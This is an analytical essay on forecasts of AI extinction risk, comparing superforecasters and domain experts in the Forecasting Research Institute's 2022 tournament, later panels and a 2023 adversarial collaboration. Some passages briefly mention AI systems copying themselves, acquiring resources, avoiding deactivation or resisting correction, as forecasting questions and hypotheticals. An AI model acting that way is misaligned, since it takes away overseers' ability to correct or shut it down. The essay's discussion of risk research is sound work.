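The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, swaps these two numbers. But a table in the same post shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which is impossible if only 80 took part. The full report gives 89 superforecasters, as do Bridget Williams and the institute in a post on the tournament's biological questions.

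Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 studied threats to humanity in general, 12 worked on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. The institute recruited them through university departments, company laboratories, blogs, Twitter and organisations concerned with existential risk, then chose the applicants with the most expertise. According to its report, the experts included well-published AI researchers from top laboratories. But Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, who recalls noticing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

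The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote their reasons. Later they worked in teams, and each team wrote a shared page with the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower estimates, and the main points of dispute. Participants could refine their forecasts as they went. For dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's estimates, and it gave prizes for good explanations.

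These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons do so | 4% | 8% |
| A cause not created by humans does so | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| Any cause does so | 9% | 20% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
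| Pathogens cause extinction | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Any cause leads to extinction | 1% | 6% |

"Extinction" here means fewer than 5,000 people remain alive. For AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, the experts are specialists in each risk. Only seven specialists answered the question about pathogens, so their median is much less reliable than the others.

### How much of the gap came from speed

AI experts may have given higher estimates because they expected AI to advance faster, or because they thought advanced AI would be more dangerous. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. Hadshar reports that, under this assumption, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction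 by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's rose from 2% to 6%.

The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and six times afterwards. Even a superforecaster certain that AGI would arrive by then would have been less worried than a typical expert who was not certain. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be rather than how soon it would arrive.

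The comparison is imperfect because the later question covered extinction from any cause, while the original covered only extinction caused by AI. The institute also asked for estimates assuming that, in some year by 2070, world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Under that assumption, the medians were 3% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, so speed may explain more of the gap than the answers about AGI suggest.

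The groups did disagree about how soon AGI would arrive, but mostly about the next few decades. Participants forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. The corresponding figures for AI experts were 46% and 87%, although only five of them answered. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their estimates of the danger.

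### Four surprises about AI

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the outcomes that it highlighted concerned what AI systems could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
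| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but neither group did well. On the olympiad question, a forecaster who said 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and one who said 2.3% gets 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

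How strongly these results favour the experts depends on whether we count them as four pieces of evidence or one. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the experts' probabilities and the superforecasters', which gives about 65 to 1. Someone who began with no opinion about which group understood AI progress better should then be 98% sure it was the experts. But a single development, the rapid improvement of language models, led to all four outcomes. If we count them as one typical question, the ratio is less than 3 to 1, and the same person should be about 74% sure.

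Other early results point the same way. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that the median superforecaster had expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million by 2024, while a leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. The Turing test requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. Superforecasters expected an AI to pass a demanding version of it in 2060 and experts expected this in 2045, but GPT-4 already seemed close. These questions add little independent evidence, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have done badly on all of them.

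The experts may also have been less certain rather than better informed. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the institute found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of the same three benchmark scores for 2030. Yet the experts had given two to three times as much probability to the scores that AI systems went on to achieve. Both findings would make sense if the two groups expected similar scores but the experts gave more probability to surprising ones. That helps when a surprise happens, but it doesn't require special knowledge of what the surprise will be.

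### Experts also expected too much of climate technology

If experts simply tend to expect more change than superforecasters do, they should do better when a technology advances quickly and worse when it advances slowly. Climate technology advanced slowly, and the experts did worse:

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual figure | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
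| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the experts expected 60 times as much. This suggests that specialists may expect too much of whatever technology they study, but it isn't evidence that AI experts in particular exaggerate, because different people made the AI and climate forecasts. AI beat expectations and carbon capture fell short of them. From these two cases, we can't tell how much of the AI experts' success came from knowledge and how much from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right in this period.

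Across all the scored questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants could not beat two very simple rules: predict no change, or extend the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or slow trends that continued, so expertise had few chances to help. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

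The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose estimates of long-run risk to trust, but accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the risks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person could pass the test by predicting no change. The test measures some useful habits, such as resisting exciting stories, but it is a poor measure of who would recognise a real break with the past. The results give no reason to trust worried forecasters more or less than calm ones.

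### Higher on every danger

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about all of these dangers. If private information explained the gap, they should have been less worried about most of them. Their median estimates of extinction risk were about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear weapons, so the relative gap was not unusually large for AI. Even for natural pathogens, which have centuries of records, the experts gave an 8% chance of an outbreak that kills more than 1% of people within five years, compared with the superforecasters' 4%. The historical rate implies about 20% by 2100, but Astral Codex Ten calls both answers reasonable because medicine has improved.

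The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Alarming evidence known only to the specialists in each field would not easily explain why the same people were more worried about all three. Knowledge of AI can explain only part of this pattern. An AI system might release a pathogen or help start a nuclear war, so someone with good reason to fear AI should fear those outcomes slightly more too.

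The biological forecasts make it look even less likely that the experts had special knowledge. Their median for extinction from pathogens was 84 times the superforecasters', yet Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. If the experts had known something alarming about engineered pathogens, it should have raised those estimates too. Williams and the institute suggest that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own.

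Selection is a more likely explanation for much of the pattern, since the institute recruited partly from organisations that exist because their staff are worried. Its call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on a forum for effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that gives high priority to preventing human extinction. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). A commenter on the institute's announcement suspects that the experts willing to take on such an unusual project were also more open than most to unusual conclusions.

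Nuclear risk doesn't fit this explanation neatly. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate among effective altruists, a 0.1% chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. The nuclear experts can't have copied their figure from his. They gave extinction a 0.55% chance, more than five times as high, even though extinction is a narrower event and they were considering a shorter period.

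Participants who were better at predicting other people's estimates gave lower estimates themselves. The five AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring, which measures this skill, had a median of 0.24% for AI extinction, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. However, Hadshar notes that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts together. Superforecasters and experts were equally good at predicting the experts' estimates. Reciprocal scoring also penalises people for using evidence that others lack, so a low score is poor evidence that a worried expert is wrong.

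*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, offers a less flattering explanation for the high estimates. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. That would also help explain why four months of discussion changed neither side's forecasts much.

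This pattern could come from bias or from a belief that AI will be harmless until it becomes very capable. Someone who believes this should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to excuse, because the participants could have found out how worried other people were.

The AI experts probably knew somewhat more than the superforecasters about how fast AI would advance, but nothing in the tournament shows that they knew more about whether it would kill people. None of the four highlighted AI results tested that, and the experts' higher estimates of the risk from AI look much like other specialists' higher estimates of other dangers.

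### How superforecasters caught up on speed

The tournament's forecasts are now four years old. Since 2025 the institute has repeatedly surveyed a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts include computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts.

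In a survey from late 2025, the two groups gave similar answers to most questions, and the experts usually expected more progress when they differed. Both groups were too cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert thought the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the score is not very precise.

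In the survey that the institute published in June 2026, it repeated a question from nine months before. Panellists had to say how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average forecasts changed as follows:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
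|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

The superforecasters ended up almost exactly where the experts had started, and the gap between the groups halved. This is what we would expect if the experts had understood something in 2025 that became obvious to everyone by 2026. But the experts moved upwards too, so they had not foreseen all of it. Individual forecasts also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Across the panel, 15% of people raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered them by more than one level.

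On other questions about speed, superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median expert said 2030. For AGI, the medians were 2047 and 2050. (These AGI dates are predictions of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The distinction matters, and the institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post for the panel, after readers found that it had blurred a similar one.)

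Superforecasters were also the group that expected AI to match their forecasting soonest, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to calling them "bullish". Even so, their date seems to have been too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that AI systems had probably caught up on the institute's own forecasting test.

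The gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of the speed of AI progress has therefore almost disappeared, as we would expect if it came from private information that has since become public. The gap would have persisted if experts had a fixed tendency to expect more change. Some of that tendency may survive in their forecasts of AI's effects on the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters expected AI to make less difference.

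### Newer forecasts of danger

Superforecasters on the panel thought a smaller AI disaster was more likely than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. Such an event is far less severe than extinction, but these forecasts suggest that superforecasters' low 2022 estimates of extinction risk did not come from a general belief that AI is safe.

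The panel's experts also seem less worried than the tournament's were. In 2022 the tournament's median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. In 2026 the panel's median expert gave a similar catastrophe a 2% chance if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The 2022 estimate was higher than both, even though it did not assume rapid progress. It is more likely that the tournament attracted unusually worried experts than that experts became calmer between 2022 and 2026, since most forecasters were raising their estimates of what AI can do. The tournament's 3% for extinction was therefore probably higher than a broader sample of AI experts would have given.

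In a separate study published in 2025, the institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a man-made epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, and whether AI would increase it. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect an AI to do this until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then checked, and reported that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it in April 2025.

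An expert who stood by both answers should therefore have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% on learning of the test result. Here, evidence about the speed of AI progress bore directly on its danger, because the experts had said in advance how much reaching this level would raise the risk. But the result showed only that they were wrong about when AI would reach it. They also judged that AI at this level would make epidemics five times as likely, and checking that would take many years of data.

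### Are these numbers any use for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that probabilities of AI extinction carry too little information to guide governments, whoever gives them. Car insurers can estimate risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that neither approach works for AI extinction, because there are no comparable past events and no accepted theory to calculate from. That leaves personal judgement, which can look more precise than it is when expressed as a number. They also doubt that success on ordinary questions shows any skill at judging very rare events.

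The tournament supports them. Participants' accuracy on short-range questions did not predict their views on long-run risks. Their estimates of AI extinction also varied enormously, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The wording of a question can matter just as much. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, their median was 5% if they answered in percentages and one in 15 million if they answered in odds. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement, expected a smaller effect on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and on experts, most of whom already had considered views. But an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of 750.

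One reply is that people can agree on priorities even when they disagree about probabilities. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, although their median estimates of AI extinction differed by a factor of eight. But when the institute asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything, superforecasters in the final survey gave more to nuclear risk than to AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the time but did not need the most money overall.

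Another reply is that a government must act on some view of the risk, even if it refuses to write down a number. Suppose a regulation would remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes extinction this century. With 8 billion people alive, the regulation would save 24 million lives on average if the experts' 3% is right and 3 million if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right. Either figure would justify a very costly regulation, so a government would not need to know which group was better informed. If the risk were only one in a million, the regulation would save about 800 lives on average, and road safety might be a better use of the money.

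Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still partly applies to this example. The calculation depends on having a reason to rule out a risk of one in a million, which the tournament doesn't provide. The calculation also assumes that the regulation removes a tenth of the risk, which nobody knows how to measure. Karger and colleagues take a middle position. They think tournaments can inform important debates, but they acknowledge that even skilled forecasters can anticipate unprecedented events only to a limited extent.

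Forecasts are more useful to policymakers when they compare courses of action. In the study of man-made epidemics, the median expert thought that compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, together with safeguards on AI models, would cut the annual risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. Both figures are still personal judgements, but an official who distrusts them can ask why the experts expect such a large drop and test whether the screening catches dangerous orders.

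## Does the gap close when both sides share their evidence?

Four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did little to change either side's estimates of AI risk, and some readers blamed the format. Participants had to discuss many other dangers in the same period, and some superforecasters may never have heard a strong case for worrying about AI. In April and May 2023, several of the tournament's organisers ran a smaller project on AI alone, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. If one side's estimates rested on evidence or arguments the other hadn't seen, eight weeks of sharing them should have brought the two sides closer.

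### Eight weeks and very little movement

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them. All 22 estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

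The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI and the importance of this century. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also debated in an online forum, and most of the sceptics questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

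| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate started at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at 167 times. Little of this narrowing clearly came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited events outside the discussions, saying that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of the historical evidence on how often other species died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

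Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a survey at the end, each side could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics, when summarising the case for worry, left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

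Stalemates of this kind are common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. Those two numbers and a person's original estimate of the risk determine how likely that person should think a catastrophe is if the event doesn't happen.

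Rosenberg and colleagues then gave each question two scores. "Value of information" measures how much one person expects their estimate to change on learning the answer, allowing for how likely each answer is. "Value of discrimination" measures how much closer two people should expect their estimates to be once they both know the answer.

Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ because Alice sees a 1% chance of that transformation and Bob a 44% chance. Whether it happens is an ideal crux, because by 2030 they would almost agree, whoever turned out to be right. If the real sceptics and concerned participants differed mainly in their short-term expectations, some question should have scored nearly as well as this one.

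None came close. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. This is how it would affect a typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael:

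| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk estimate after such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if there is none | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues average the two people's odds to get a single probability for the finding, about 22%. The expected gap is then 22% of 30.3 plus 78% of 19.2, or about 21.7 points. On average, learning the answer would close about one point of the gap, or roughly 5%. (Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the figure at 5.35%.) The gap would shrink mainly because Yael would become less worried if METR found nothing. A positive finding would widen the gap.

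Even the one-point reduction depends on whose probability for METR's finding we use. At Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points, but at Yael's 31.5% it stays at 22.7, because nobody can expect new evidence to change their own estimate on average. We can expect a question to narrow a gap only if the two people disagree about the likely answer. Blake and Yael disagree about what METR will find by a factor of two, whereas their risk estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

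Questions about the speed of AI progress were poor cruxes. Whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles by itself, or whether American economic growth would average 4%, made no difference to the median person on either side. The groups disagreed sharply on a longer-range question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. This was still a poor crux, because participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some argued that an AI boom on that scale would show that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of dangerous AI to come.

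### What the stalemate rules out

The project gave its 22 participants time to share arguments and read public evidence, but the gap was still 167-fold after eight weeks. Differences in the arguments and public evidence they had seen therefore can't explain much of the gap among these participants. The project gave nobody access to AI companies' unpublished results, so it provides almost no evidence about whether that information contributes to the gap.

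The choice of participants also limits the conclusion. The sceptics had already spent months in the 2022 tournament, where they could hear the case for worry, and they qualified only because their estimates were below 1%. A superforecaster whom those arguments had persuaded could not have joined as a sceptic. Sharing the evidence again was therefore likely to have little effect on this group, and we can learn little from the result about how it would affect other people.

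Different priors are one remaining explanation. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both are real historical patterns, and no fact the two sides exchanged could show which one AI will follow.

The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about why. One pointed out that this is a general difference in outlook only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, it may be special pleading, which would be a bias. Another suggested that people who predict a break with history have to argue at length, while their opponents can point to the record. Researchers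 could tell these explanations apart by giving both groups long arguments about past technologies that neither has a stake in, including some that broke with history and some that did not.

Distrust is easier to see in the data. Each side's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, but the sceptics' median would not move. One sceptic explained that the researchers think very differently, so if their current views aren't convincing, their new ones might not be either.

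People may have good reasons to defer to their own peers, whose reasoning they know better. But if both sides do this, a discovery that convinces one group can leave the other's estimate unchanged.

### Evidence that nobody can pass on

Perhaps the evidence is real but takes more than eight weeks to convey, or can't be conveyed at all. For example, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen believed that free will is incompatible with determinism. David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired, understood all of his arguments and still believed the opposite. Van Inwagen was inclined to think that he must have some insight that Lewis lacked and that he could not communicate.

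Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, describes a more ordinary kind of unshareable evidence, which she calls personal information. Suppose a colleague who is normally as good at arithmetic as you insists that two and two do not make four. You know that you aren't joking, drugged or exhausted, but you can't be as sure about your colleague. On Lackey's account, that difference entitles you to keep your view only if your belief was already highly justified. Nobody's estimate of AI risk is as secure as two plus two, so knowing that you are sober and sincere is a poor reason to ignore an opponent.

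Van Inwagen's kind of insight is more relevant to AI. Someone who has trained AI systems for years may have a sense of how those systems go wrong that can't be put into words. But a superforecaster who has watched hundreds of dramatic predictions fail may have a similar sense of which predictions will fail. Lewis could have claimed a private insight too. If both sides can make the claim, it favours neither until someone shows that one side's insight is more reliable.

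Under the agreement theorem, people can agree without sharing their evidence, so a sceptic who trusted the concerned group's insight should move towards 20% even without having that insight. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that obstacles to sharing data can also stop people from finding out each other's honest estimates. In the 2023 project, though, both sides explained and discussed their forecasts for weeks. Evidence that can't be communicated can therefore explain why the arguments failed, but the estimates should still have moved closer together unless the two sides also distrusted each other's judgement or had different priors.

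A forecaster can earn trust for an insight they can't explain by being right repeatedly, as a wine taster can by naming vineyards blindfolded. Several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-range questions, which is a reason to take them seriously. But it isn't a reason to accept their 20% estimate, because accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk in the tournament.

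### Are the worried better informed?

If learning about AI safety makes people worried, those who know the most should be the most worried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found this pattern among 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. The experts rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who said they knew this idea better were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI.

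The experts' answers about another idea, scalable oversight, show a larger difference. This means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity with safety research than to disagreement with it. (The abstract puts the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence at 21%, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

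The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and taking catastrophic risks seriously was only 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had found through an AI safety fellowship. They were far more worried than the other experts and knew the terms from their work, so this small group could have produced much of the correlation. The response rate was only about 10%, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

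Even a strong correlation between knowing the safety arguments and being worried wouldn't show which causes the other. Suppose a survey of 100 experts finds that 12 of the 20 who know the arguments well are worried, compared with 24 of the other 80. If learning the arguments makes people worried, teaching the arguments to those 80 should raise the number who are worried from 24 to 48. If people study the arguments because they are already worried, the number should stay at about 24.

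A sceptic could also reverse Field's argument and conclude that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work, because the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. That correlation has the same two explanations.

Only an experiment can separate them, and Field included a small one. Each expert read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the differences were too small to show that the warnings had any effect. This is weak evidence against learning, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the final part of the survey.

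A better study would pay AI researchers with no firm opinion to take a course lasting several weeks. It would randomly assign them to study the case for worry, the case against it, both cases or an unrelated subject, and ask for their estimates before the course, just after it and a year later. A one-sided course might persuade people without teaching them anything true, so the study should also ask participants to forecast the results of upcoming safety tests. If the case for worry contains real information about danger, those who studied it should make more accurate forecasts.

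### Facts, mechanisms and forecasts

If the two sides disagreed only because one knew more facts, their arguments should clash mainly over facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to analyse guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to 2026. The models broke each argument into premises, including unstated ones, then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones to find where the reasoning conflicted. The paper's counts of "root" disagreements exclude any that would disappear if the two people settled another one.

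| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: how one thing leads to another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The few remaining disagreements are about definitions. Guests stated many facts but disagreed about relatively few of them. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about speed (whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up) and danger (whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one).

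These results fit the idea that people interpret the same evidence differently, but they don't rule out private information. Suppose an employee has watched an unreleased model resist correction in a test. The employee might say on a podcast, without mentioning the test, that capable AI systems tend to resist correction. The language models would classify that as a causal claim, even though it rests on private evidence. Koçak and colleagues describe where the speakers' stated arguments diverge and make no claim about why the speakers hold their views.

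### How much of the disagreement is about speed

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for AI progress by 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants gave each scenario a probability and then forecast the economy under each, so disagreement about the speed of AI progress can be separated from disagreement about its consequences.

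The groups expected similar progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports that the average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance. AI experts, including staff at AI companies, gave it 62%, and superforecasters gave it 55%.

The researchers then split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into the variance between scenarios and the variance within them. Suppose forecasts of economic growth average 2% if AI progress is slow and 3% if it is rapid, and the two scenarios are equally likely. Each average is half a point from the overall average of 2.5%, so the variance between scenarios is 0.5², or 0.25. If forecasts within each scenario typically differ from that scenario's average by two points, the variance within scenarios is 2², or 4. The difference between slow and rapid progress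 would then account for only 0.25 of the total variance of 4.25, or about 6%.

The real figure was similar. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the researchers as attributing 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. Nearly all the rest came from different beliefs about how AI of a given capability would affect the economy. Some economists stressed that new technologies take decades to spread, or that shortages of energy and chips would limit growth, while the most optimistic forecasters expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh such obstacles.

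The 5.2% probably understates the importance of speed. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two people who both imagine rapid progress until 2030 may expect very different progress over the following 20 years, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about effects.

The 2023 project allows a rough version of the same calculation for catastrophe. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant thought there was an 88% chance. If all the risk comes from such AI, their final estimates of 0.12% and 20% imply risks of about 0.13% and 23% once it exists, so the gap remains about as wide when both sides assume that it will arrive.

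However, the two sides disagreed about how soon capable AI would become dominant. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics expected AI to need much better robots, and thought people might choose not to deploy it widely. Over the next thousand years, they saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse, compared with the concerned group's 40%. Many participants acknowledged that a thousand-year forecast is little more than a guess, but these answers suggest that evidence about how quickly AI gains control of machines, money and institutions would narrow the gap more than higher test scores would.

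## How much do AI company employees know that outsiders do not?

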